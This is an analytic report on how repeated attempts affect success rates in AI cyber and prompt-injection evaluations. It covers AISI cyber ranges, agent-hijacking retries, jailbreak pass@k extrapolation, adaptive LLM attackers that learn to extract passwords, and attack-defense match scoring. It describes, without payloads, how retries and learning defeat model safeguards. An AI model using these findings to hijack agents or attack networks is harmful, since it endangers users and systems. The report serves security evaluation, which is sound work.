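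According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt was a single run of up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, so the attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* was already behind the strongest available model.

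A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With only ten runs each, the difference could be chance, but small gains at each milestone can also produce a gap this large. If the nine milestones were equally hard and independent, a model would need about an 87% chance of passing each one to finish 3 runs in 10, and about a 94% chance to finish 6 in 10.

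Failed attempts in these runs used up tokens but had no other consequence. AISI states that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models weren't penalized for actions that would set off alerts. It therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The ranges also began after the attacker had gained initial access, so the completion rates don't cover that step.

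Suppose a defender had an independent 10% chance of noticing the attacker and ending the run at each milestone. Then 39% of otherwise successful runs would get through all nine unnoticed, and the completion rate would fall from 30% to about 12%. AISI hasn't measured this detection rate for the range, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger.

AISI said in both posts that it planned to add active defenses. Its later range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models completed the range in every run that wasn't cut short, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had turned off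 the models' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

Zero Energy is only a partial test of the view that failed attempts hurt the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had automatic protection on individual machines, but no security team and no human or AI response to incidents. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no passwords. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

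Such a team would have time to act. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, far longer than the 20 minutes to 2 hours that defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* needed when they noticed the attacker at all. But the Astra models might be quieter than Opus 4.6, and some of their work may have left no trace on the network. Help Net Security also reports that the Astra models built and repaired their own tools. If agents can do this with little effort for every campaign, a defender who studies one failed attempt will recognize less in the next, which weakens Hutchins and colleagues' argument about reuse.

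Even without a live defender, an evaluator could estimate how often a failed attempt would end the attack by recording the alerts from each run and asking a security team which ones it would have acted on. Suppose the team would have permanently shut the attacker out in four of Mythos Preview's seven failed runs on "The Last Ones". Then q would be 4/7, and the chance of eventual success would be 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or 43%, compared with 30% for a single attempt and 100% for unlimited attempts. The team would have to review the successful runs too, because an early alarm could have stopped some of them.

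### Attacks that avoid the cost

Some attacks have only one stage. Lohn cites Heartbleed, a software flaw that let attackers read other users' private information from web servers. Those servers had to be open to the public, so an attacker had few other defenses to pass. A prompt injection can be similar, because one hidden message may be enough to make an agent take a harmful action. The defender has fewer chances to catch such an attack, and the five-stage arithmetic doesn't apply.

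An attacker can also make failed attempts in private. Lohn notes that someone can search open-source software for flaws without sending anything to the target. Suppose each attempt against a private copy has a 5% chance of producing a working exploit, and a working exploit succeeds against the real system 80% of the time. The attacker can retry on the copy at no risk until an exploit works, then attack the real system once with an 80% chance of success, even if a failure there would end the operation. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt because failure can end the operation would report 5%.

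Rehearsal works less well when the attack depends on facts about a particular network. In the CYBER RANGES exercises, the attackers moved between machines mainly with passwords and other credentials they found along the way. An outsider can copy a company's software but usually not its passwords or its employees' habits, so part of the attack has to happen where the defender can see it.

An attacker who spreads attempts over many victims, like the one Zhuo and colleagues describe, can also move on to the next company after a failure. A single-attempt score may therefore suit each company but understate what the attacker can achieve. An attacker can also move on within one network. On the small MHBench network, the attacker met a defended web server and got in through an undefended one with the same flaw.

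Failure at one company can still make an attack less likely to work at the next, because defenders share what they learn. Lohn describes automated systems that pass on the signs of a newly discovered attack, so the next company may be ready to block it before it arrives. The warning helps only if defenders can act on it. Hardware flaws are often difficult to patch, so an attacker who reveals one may be able to keep using it elsewhere.

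## Whether repeated attempts are independent

Two attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't change the other's chance of success. If a trial allows 100 attempts per target and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the attacker will get into more than 99% of targets on average. But if every attempt on a target ends the same way as the first, the attacker will still get into only 5% of them.

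Real attempts depart from independence for several reasons. Some targets are harder than others, so an attacker who has just failed is probably facing a hard one. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts better than earlier ones. Attacker and defender may also know about the same weaknesses, in which case the attacker can try a long list and find every item closed. (A failure that alerts the defender, the subject of the previous section, is a further reason.)

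### Cases that held out for 25 attempts

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, measured how much retries help an attacker against an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each scenario, the agent came across a prompt injection in data it read while working on an ordinary task. The injections had five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. Each attempt was one run of the agent.

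With one attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%, which means the attack failed every time in a fifth of the cases. If every case had the same 57% chance per attempt, the probability of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, and the average would have reached practically 100%. Even an attack with a 10% chance per attempt would fail all 25 times only 7% of the time, so in many of these cases the attack must work rarely or never.

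The five goals also had very different success rates. The attack that made the agent run a malicious program often worked, while file theft seldom did, so the 57% average doesn't represent either.

### One average, several curves

Suppose an attacker succeeds in 10% of single attempts, averaged over 100 targets. The table shows three ways to get this average, assuming that attempts on each target are independent.

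| Attempts per target | All 100 targets: 10% chance | 10 targets: 82% chance; 90 targets: 2% chance | 10 targets: always; 90 targets: never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 15% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 88% | 10% |

An evaluator who made one attempt per target couldn't tell these cases apart, but after 100 attempts on each, the attacker has broken into nearly every target in one case and only ten in another.

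The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives the highest of the three curves, as it always does when targets differ in difficulty and attackers don't learn between attempts. An easy target counts only once, so most of the successes against it are repeats that don't add to the number of targets breached. More targets would fall if they all had the same average success rate.

In the middle column, the first attempt succeeds on 10% of targets. That removes most of the easy targets, so a second attempt on the rest succeeds only 3.6% of the time, and the rate soon settles at 2%. An attacker who can choose among victims would do better to try a new target than to retry an old one.

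Published results for Anthropic's models show the same pattern. The next table compares them with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Target | One attempt | Predicted by the formula | Reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 57% | 100% at 25 | 80% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 4.7% | 99% at 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 100% at 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
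| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% at 15 | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% at 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |

Every reported rate is below the prediction. For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts that the attacker would reach a 78.6% success rate after about eight attempts rather than 200. The gap is smaller in the last two rows, partly because few targets are compromised within 15 attempts at such low rates.

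For Opus 4.5, the published rates at one, ten and 100 attempts also show that later attempts were much less likely to succeed than early ones. Among cases in which every earlier attempt had failed, the second through tenth attempts each succeeded about 3.9% of the time on average, compared with only about 0.65% for the eleventh through hundredth.

### Predicting success at large numbers of attempts

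A developer might want to know the success rate after 10,000 attempts but be able to run only 20 per target. The pass@k estimator requires at least k attempts on each target, so the developer would have to extrapolate from the attempts already made.

If each attempt on a target succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in two independent attempts is 2p − p², so pass@2 depends on the average of p² across targets as well as the average of p. Testing each target once gives only the average of p, even with a million targets. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove the general result that n independent attempts per task determine pass@k for k up to n but, apart from special cases, leave a range of possible values for any larger k. Testing more tasks makes the estimates for k up to n more precise but does not narrow that range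 to a point.

CAISI's two published success rates, 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25, are compatible with very different rates after 100. Two hypothetical scenarios roughly match both figures. If the attack has a 71% chance per attempt in 80% of cases and never works in the rest, the success rate is still 80% after 100 attempts. If it always works in 56% of cases and has a 3% chance per attempt in the other 44%, the rate reaches 98%. A defender would want to know which scenario is true but can't tell from the two published rates.

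Singh and Singh measured the uncertainty on public data with 10,000 recorded runs for each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. They asked what an evaluator with only 16 runs per problem could conclude about the failure rate after 1,000 runs. The highest failure rate consistent with the data was 1.5 times the lowest in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. With 64 runs per problem, the ranges narrowed sharply, to about 3% for the two mathematics cases that had been widest.

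To get a single prediction, researchers have to assume something about how difficulty varies. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the success chances of different problems follow a beta distribution, which is flexible and has two parameters. They fit the parameters to the observed successes and failures and calculate pass@k from the fitted curve. They also use more of their attempts on hard problems. Problems with a 25% or a 75% chance per attempt will almost certainly be solved within 100 attempts, but the difference between a 0.1% and a 1% chance still matters a great deal.

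Kazdan and colleagues compared their predictions with results from 10,000 attempts at each programming problem, mathematics problem and harmful request. Their method came closest to the true values. A common alternative, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of the success rates, often predicted rates above 100%.

The beta assumption can still be wrong. A beta distribution with an average of 10% (parameters 0.1 and 0.9) predicts a 26% success rate after ten attempts, almost the same as the mixture of easy and hard targets in the first table. After 100 attempts it predicts 41%, while the mixture reaches 88%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports this problem in jailbreak tests. Some harmful requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100. No single beta distribution could represent both, so the researchers had to add a separate group of requests with no chance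 of success.

A few hard cases can also determine the failure rate after many attempts. In one of Singh and Singh's datasets, a model solved 126 of 127 school mathematics problems in more than 20% of runs, but solved the last one in only 13 of 10,000 runs. That one problem accounts for nearly all the failures left after 1,000 attempts. With one method of estimating the success rates, a beta-based forecast understated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85. A forecast fitted mostly to easy targets may therefore overstate how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

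### Attempts before the first success

Another way to check whether the chance of success stays constant is to count failures until the first success. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, ran a public contest against a simulated email assistant. In each attempt, participants submitted one email for the assistant to read, and won if it got past the defenses and made the assistant send an unauthorized message. In the main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions. The assistant ran on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, both 2024 models.

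The table covers three defenses that try to detect malicious emails. The text classifier uses only the email's wording, TaskTracker examines a model's internal activity before and after the model reads the email, and the judge is a language model instructed to flag attacks. The last column gives the standard deviation (a measure of spread) that a constant chance of success would produce.

| Defense | Mean attempts before a team's first success | Standard deviation | Expected with a constant chance |
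|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 426 | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 159 | 519 | 160 |
| Language-model judge | 506 | 948 | 507 |

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the number of failures before the first success has a mean of (1 − p)/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, which are nearly equal when p is small. In the contest, the standard deviation was about five times the mean for the text classifier, three times for TaskTracker and twice for the judge. Some teams succeeded almost at once while others needed many hundreds of attempts, so "89 attempts" poorly describes what a given attacker would need.

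Some of the spread comes from pooling scenarios, since Abdelnabi and colleagues varied how many emails the assistant read and how it selected them. In one scenario, the number of attempts against the text classifier had a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 74, which is not far from what a constant chance of success per attempt would produce. In another, the mean was 157 and the standard deviation 669. Teams also differed in skill, and many worked on one version of the task until they solved it, then reused their approach on the others, where they needed few attempts. The spread therefore reflects learning as well as differences in difficulty.

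The means also leave out teams that gave up. In one scenario with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier succeeded, compared with 44% for TaskTracker and 32% for the judge. Suppose 100 teams each make 500 failed attempts, after which 32 succeed and 68 quit. The mean for successful teams is 500, but the 100 teams together made about 1,560 failed attempts per success. The published figures probably understate the effort needed, especially for the stronger defenses.

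Repeated attempts never succeeded against some targets. In a second phase with stronger defenses, participants made another 90,916 submissions across 24 versions of the task. None beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defenses ran together.

### Attackers that learn

Learning has the opposite effect, raising the attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success and gains one percentage point after each failure. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 43%, compared with 10% if it learned nothing.

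*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this directly. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model tries to make another break a rule, for example by revealing a password or approving unsafe code. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and stops at its first success. It sees its earlier messages, the defender's replies and the score after each round. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds. This report counts each round as an attempt.

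Jain and colleagues ran 945 contests with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests, depending on the defending model. Within 15 rounds, they had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Their abstract on the ICML site gives an earlier range of 8.3% to 19.0%. The next table pools the three defenders and compares the results with independent attempts at the first-round rate.

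| Rounds allowed | Attacker has succeeded | Predicted from the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 11.4% | 4.7% |

Here the reported rates are above the prediction. Differences in difficulty can only lower the curve, so something must have made later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. The first-round rate is based on only three successes, and its true value could be as high as about 0.9%, but even that rate would give less than 3% after three rounds if attempts were independent.

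Most of the improvement came early. The attackers had three successes in the first round, an average of 16 per round in the second and third, and about five to seven per round after that. They may have learned most from the first reply and then reached the harder scenarios. They may also have used the first round to probe the defender, in which case first-round scores understate what they could have done with only one attempt.

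A controlled experiment separates the effect of learning from the effect of the number of attempts. In three of the scenarios, attackers had 15 attempts per contest. Those that could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while those that couldn't see them failed in all 36, a total of 540 attempts. Jain and colleagues note that two of the 13 successes are doubtful, because the attacker had repaired the unsafe code before the defender approved it. Excluding those two still leaves a large difference, with 11 successes against none.

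The benefit depended on the attacker. In 18 contests each with access to their own history, Opus succeeded in 11 and GPT-5.4 in two. Retries seem to help a model much more if it can work out why it failed. However, 18 contests per attacker is a small sample, and attackers' refusals may have affected the scores.

The pass@k estimator also fails when an attacker learns from earlier attempts, because it treats the recorded attempts as interchangeable. If most successes come after several failures, three attempts drawn at random from the record don't represent the attacker's first three. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* assumes independent runs when it derives the estimator's margin of error, and the predictions by Kazdan and colleagues don't cover attackers that learn.

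Learning raises the success curve and differences in difficulty lower it, so the two can cancel out. A curve that matches the formula is therefore weak evidence that attempts are independent. An evaluator can test for learning by repeating some runs with the attacker's history removed, as Jain and colleagues did.

### What carries over to the next target

Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests, unchanged, against all three models. The messages worked in 67% of trials against the model that had originally lost and in 12% of trials against the other two. Since a sequence that has already beaten a model still fails against it a third of the time, repeating it has some value. Against a different model, the attacker usually has to start learning again.

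Messages that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only six of 114. This fits the result from Gray Swan's Arena, where attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on weaker ones.

Learning carries over better when the model stays the same and only the task changes. CAISI and the UK's AISI developed new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of the ordinary tasks in a simulated workplace, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. At 11%, an attacker would need about 14 independent attempts for an 81% chance of success. The new attacks needed only one attempt for the same chance because the researchers had already made their failed attempts on the other tasks.

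### Defenders that remember

The defenders in *Adaptive Adversaries* had no memory, which matches the case where an attacker can open a new session for every attempt. When Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds, an Opus attacker's success rate over three scenarios fell from 57.4% (31 of 54 contests) to 31.5% (17 of 54). When they also told the attacker that the defender would remember, the rate was 14.8%, but both the attacker and the defender then differed from the memoryless trials.

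Most of the drop from 57.4% to 31.5% came from one scenario, in which the attacker tries to slip an account number into a list of tasks from a meeting. The attacker's successes there fell from 13 of 18 to one of 18. They fell only from 13 to 11 in the scenario where the defender has to protect another user's password, and stayed at five in the one where it judges a conference paper. How much memory reduces the benefit of retrying therefore depends on the task, and memory helps only if the defender can tell that the messages come from the same attacker.

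### When both sides know the same weaknesses

Learning aside, an attacker runs out of new things to try. In Lohn's example, a defending agent has closed a million weaknesses, an attacking agent knows a thousand, and each weakness counts as one attempt. Retrying a closed weakness adds nothing, so a cap above 1,000 attempts makes no difference to this attacker.

The attacker has a 63% chance of knowing an open weakness (1 − 0.999^1000) if the defender has closed 99.9% of all weaknesses and the thousand the attacker knows are a random sample of them. If the defender had closed 99.99%, the chance would be about 10%, and at 99% it would be almost 100%.

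Lohn adds that a campaign may need several weaknesses. If it needs two open ones, the 63% chance falls to 26%.

In Lohn's other case, the defender finds everything the attacker finds, so the chance is zero. Reality is probably between the two cases, since some flaws are obvious to any competent searcher and others are found by luck. The table assumes the defender is certain to have closed a given share of the flaws on the attacker's list and has a 99.9% chance of having closed each of the rest.

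| Share of the attacker's list that the defender is certain to have closed | Weaknesses left to chance | Attacker knows at least one open weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 50% | 500 | 39% |
| 90% | 100 | 10% |
| 99% | 10 | 1% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

The defender closes about a million weaknesses in every row, yet the attacker's chance of having a way in ranges from 63% to zero. The attacker's list of weaknesses can also overlap with the defender's less than it would by chance, because an attacker with unusual training or tools may look where the defender doesn't. If the defender has closed only 99% of that attacker's list, the attacker almost certainly has a way in.

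The evidence is mixed on whether running the same model on both sides produces a large overlap. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Gemini succeeded against itself in 24 of 105 contests and against each of the other models in seven. Opus did about as well against itself (15 of 105) as against GPT-5.4 (16). These defenders had to recognize attacks as they arrived and could not close weaknesses in advance, so the comparison with Lohn's example is loose, but the results show that a model can fall for attacks it can write. In *BountyBench*, too, the agent that patched 90% of bugs exploited two it failed to patch.

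An evaluator can measure how much the attacker's and defender's findings overlap by having each search the same system separately and comparing the results. If the defender has closed 48 of the attacker's 50 findings, only the other two are worth trying, and repeating attempts on the 48 will not help.

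## What should count as a successful defense

A trial's result can depend as much on what the defender must do to get credit as on how many attempts the attacker gets. An evaluator can ask the defender to patch one flaw, patch a certain share of the flaws, keep the service running, keep the attacker out, or do all of these.

### Seven scores from the same matches

The 23 matches that Balassone and colleagues ran on Hack The Box, with Claude Sonnet 4 on both sides, show how much scores can vary with the definition of a successful defense. The table scores the 46 defending teams in seven ways. Balassone and colleagues report four of them, and the other three (no intrusion, full availability, and both at once) are counts from their match-by-match results.

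| What the defending team had to achieve | Teams (of 46) | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intrusion | 33 | 71.7% | 57.5–82.7% |
| Find at least one vulnerability | 28 | 60.9% | 46.5–73.6% |
| Patch at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% | 40.2–67.8% |
| Keep the service fully available | 25 | 54.3% | 40.2–67.8% |
| No intrusion and full availability | 18 | 39.1% | 26.4–53.5% |
| A patch and full availability | 11 | 23.9% | 13.9–37.9% |
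| A patch, full availability and no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% | 7.6–28.2% |

The attackers gained initial access in 13 of the 46 results (28.3%, interval 17.3–42.5%). The defenders scored higher than 28.3% on five of the measures and lower on two.

The defenders' score rises by more than 56 percentage points from the strictest measure to the most lenient. If each match were an independent attempt with a 28.3% chance of success, the attackers would need six attempts to gain that much. Five attempts would raise their score to 81%, and six would raise it to 86%.

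Coverage is missing from the table because the researchers had no list of the machines' vulnerabilities. A patch score like the 90% in *BountyBench* is a form of coverage, because it is the share of listed bugs that the agent fixed.

### Lenient and strict standards

"At least one patch" is also a one-success measure, and in these matches patched hosts were not broken into less often. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 hosts with a patch (32%) and 5 of the 21 without one (24%). That difference could easily be due to chance, and it doesn't mean that patching did harm. Some attackers may have got in before the patch, and a flaw that is easy for the defender to find is probably easy for the attacker to find too.

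The standard for a successful attack can also be stricter, because initial access is only the first stage of taking over a machine. Six teams (13.0%) went on to capture the flag in an ordinary user's account, and one (2.2%) captured the flag that requires full control. The next table pairs the lenient and strict standards.

| | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (initial access; at least one patch) | 13 of 46 | 25 of 46 |
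| Strict (full control; patch, full availability and no intrusion) | 1 of 46 | 7 of 46 |

The defenders lead in both rows. The attackers lead only when the evaluator compares their lenient score with a strict score for the defenders. However, the 15-minute limit lowered the strict attack score because taking full control requires several steps in a row.

### What the tests can support

Balassone and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to compare the attackers' 28.3% with three of the defenders' scores. The test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal.

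| Compared with initial access (28.3%) | Attackers' rate minus defenders' | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one patch (54.3%) | −26.1 points | −45.5 to −6.7 | 0.019 |
| Patch and full availability (23.9%) | +4.3 points | −13.6 to +22.3 | 0.81 |
| Patch, full availability and no intrusion (15.2%) | +13.0 points | −3.6 to +29.7 | 0.21 |

Only the first of the three differences is statistically significant. Balassone and colleagues describe the result under the stricter measures as "near-parity", but failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that two rates are equal. The last interval is compatible with an attackers' lead of almost 30 points. The researchers would have needed about 155 results for each role, more than three times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points at these rates.

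Equal success rates for attacker and defender would also be hard to interpret, because a defender can fail by breaking a service that nobody attacked, whereas an attacker fails by not getting in. No theory predicts that equally skilled agents should score the same on the two tasks.

The evidence for the significant result is weaker than it looks from the p-value. The researchers treated the 46 results as independent and called this choice conservative, but the two teams in a match share a machine, so their results may be correlated. Patched hosts outnumbered intrusions in 10 of the 23 matches, intrusions outnumbered patched hosts in four, and the numbers were equal in nine. If neither role had an advantage, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time. That test ignores how large the difference was in each match, and a test that includes it gives a p-value of about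 0.05.

Repeated machines also affect the comparison between defense and attack. Four machines appear twice in the results, although the paper's text gives the number as three. In the second matches on those machines, defenders patched seven of eight hosts and attackers got into none. Without those four matches, 18 of 38 teams patched something and 13 of 38 gained access, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

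### Failures without an intrusion

By the strictest measure, 39 of the 46 teams failed to defend their host. Only 13 of those failures involved an intrusion. In another 15, the service lost some availability. In the remaining 11, the service ran without interruption, but the defender had patched nothing.

Under the strictest measure, the match on a machine called Snowbell produced two failed defenses of this last kind. Neither team got in or patched anything, and both services stayed up throughout. The platform scored the match as a 200–200 draw, with both teams earning the maximum for availability.

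Requiring a patch prevents a defender that did nothing from getting credit when a weak attacker never finds a way in. But this only partly solves the problem, because an attacker can also fail against a patched host for reasons unrelated to the patch. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that in a few cases they couldn't tell whether an attack failed because of a good defense, a faulty exploit, an undiscovered flaw or an agent that did little.

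A better solution is to run the same attacker against the same host without a defender. If the attacker gets in 60% of the time without a defender and 28% with one, the defender has prevented about half of the intrusions, whether or not it patched anything. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used this design, though with very few sessions per condition. With such a control, "no intrusion and full availability" would be the most useful of the seven measures, since that is what the server's owner wants.

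The availability requirement had the largest effect on the defenders' score. Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 lost some availability. So did 7 of the 21 teams that patched nothing, so not every interruption came from a patch. The defending agents often interrupted the service by changing settings unrelated to any vulnerability, such as those for remote login. The measure is also all-or-nothing, so a team with 175 of 200 availability points fails just as a team with zero does.

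Uptime also decided most of the matches under the platform's own rules. Of the 11 matches with a winner, Balassone and colleagues attribute three to captured flags. But in two of those three, the teams had equal flag points and the winner had better uptime.

The trial has further limitations. The attacking agents had trouble with a tool for controlling a remote machine, and operators had to steer them toward alternatives, which took up time in a short match. Limits on access to the model also slowed the agents. The paper's first two authors work for Alias Robotics, as do most of the researchers behind *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, and the paper closes with a call for defenders to adopt the company's agent software. Nobody can repeat the trial on the same platform, because Hack The Box discontinued these matches in June 2025.

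### A combined score for attack and defense

Alias Robotics then built its own matches. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) set models against each other on ten machines for 20 minutes each. Each team again had one attacking and one defending agent. The company's model, alias1, won on two machines, tied on four and lost on four against GPT-5. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, tied on five and lost on two. Across the 20 contests, alias1 had five wins, six losses and nine ties, which gives no reason to think it was better or worse than its opponents overall.

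Each team's score combines attack and defense points. A team earns 100 points for a user flag, 200 for a flag that requires full control and 13 for each round its service is up. It loses points for service failures and damaged flags. The referee checks services every 60 seconds. If each check is one round, a service that stays up for the whole match earns 260 points, nearly as much as both flags together. A team whose service is down for eight rounds misses out on 104 points, more than a user flag is worth. A team could win without ever breaking in, so the results don't show whether these models were better at attack or at defense.

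Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also present win rates of 20–40% as success rates, and compare them with scores of around 70% on tests of security knowledge. A win rate depends on the opponent, so two perfect teams would tie on every machine and both have a "success rate" of zero. The researchers' timelines, which show few captured flags and frequent service failures, are more direct evidence that the agents struggled.

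A second set of matches compared agent software on two easy machines. The headline result is that the company's agent scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best. That figure uses the agent's best score on each machine from its four matches, while each competitor had only one match. The extra attempts therefore inflated the agent's score in what was supposed to be a comparison of designs. The averages show a smaller lead, with the company's agent earning 69.6% of the available points and the next two earning 42.6% each.

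### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA faced the same choice of metrics before language models could attack or defend. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, seven automated systems competed over 96 rounds in the final on August 4, 2016. Each system had to run a set of small network programs with planted vulnerabilities. It could replace its own programs with repaired versions and attack those of the other six.

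DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) set a strict standard for defense, stating that a successful system "will mitigate all vulnerabilities" in its software. The rules left the scoring method for later. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, a guide for competitors, gives the basic formula, which multiplies three terms. The blogger fuzyll, in *the only winning move*, found the version for the final in the event brochure, after the broadcast had shown two contradictory formulas:

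score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

*House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), written by four people who worked on the contest's scoring, explains the terms. Availability runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many functional tests the program passes and how much slower or larger it has become. Security is 2 if no competitor's exploit works against the program in that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation, the attack term, is 1 plus the share of the six opponents that the team's exploits beat.

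A system could launch an exploit up to ten times per round against each program of each opponent, and failed launches carried no penalty. The table gives the score for one program in one round.

| What happened in the round | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incoming attacks failed, none of the team's own worked | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| One of ten attacks by an opponent worked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
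| All ten attacks by an opponent worked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| The team was replacing the program | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All incoming attacks failed, the team beat all six opponents | 1 | 2 | 2 | 400 |

The maximum of 400 matches the official scoreboard, *Scores as of this round*. The security term reflects the one-success asymmetry, since a defender that blocks nine of ten attacks scores the same as one that blocks none. One successful attack halves the score for the round, but further successes don't lower it any more.

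Free attempts affected how the systems played. Some launched generic exploits whenever they had no working one. One system's exploits guessed a secret value at random, and the guess was right once. Price and colleagues point out that even useless attacks created traffic that opponents had to analyze and that could hide a real attack. One team took advantage of its opponents' eagerness to attack by planting a decoy flaw in its programs. The flaw was easy to find but impossible to reach on the contest's hardware, and several opponents wrote exploits for it. This defense would earn no credit under a coverage score because it removed no vulnerability.

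### When patching lowered the score

The availability term penalized patching. A program scored zero in the round when its team replaced it, because the organizers wanted to imitate the harm of downtime. A team that patched before any attack therefore lost 200 points, while a team that waited lost nothing unless an attack worked. If one did and the team immediately deployed a good patch, it lost 100 points in the round of the attack and 200 in the next, for a total of 300.

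Let a be the chance that some opponent will eventually exploit the program. A team that waits loses 300a points on average, and a team that patches early loses 200, so patching early is better only if a is above two-thirds. This calculation assumes that the team's own exploits score nothing on that program and that patches don't slow the program down.

In the final, competitors proved only 20 of the 82 sets of programs vulnerable. If a is 20/82, or 24%, a team would lose about 73 points on average by waiting, compared with 200 by patching early. Price and colleagues also conclude that teams would have scored higher by patching only after an attack. Yet one team replaced all but three of its programs, apparently regardless of whether anyone had attacked them.

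The other 62 sets also contained planted flaws, yet a team that left them unpatched got full marks for security. That team had failed by the standard in the 2014 rules. In the qualifying round a year earlier, the organizers had tested every repaired program against their own exploits, and a team that stopped none of them scored zero for that program. They dropped this test for the final because they expected the programs to change in response to attacks. Price and colleagues think keeping it might have given teams more reason to defend.

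Counting only actual attacks measures how a defender did against these six opponents, while testing with the organizers' own exploits measures whether the flaw is gone, which matters if a stronger attacker arrives later. Waiting for the first successful attack would also be a worse strategy for most companies than it was in the contest, because a single intrusion can do far more damage than a short interruption.

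### Coverage as a set of attacks

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, give coverage a formal definition and ask when it can become complete. At the start of round t, let Xₜ be the set of attacks that are possible against the system, and Dₜ the set of attacks that the current defense stops. The residual set contains the attacks that are possible and still work:

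Vₜ = Xₜ \ Dₜ

If Xₜ is finite, coverage is the share of its members that are also in Dₜ. If Xₜ contains 1,000 possible attacks and ten are in the residual set, coverage is 99%.

In each round, testing may discover some of the attacks in Vₜ, and the defender repairs what it has discovered. The main theorem on coverage makes three assumptions. Every open attack has at least some fixed chance ε of discovery in each round, every discovery leads to a repair that works, and later updates never undo an earlier repair. If there are N possible attacks and T is the round in which the last one closes, then

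P(T > t) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ

A given attack is still open after t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The probability that at least one of the N attacks is still open is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. This bound shrinks toward zero as t grows, so the defender eventually closes every attack with probability 1.

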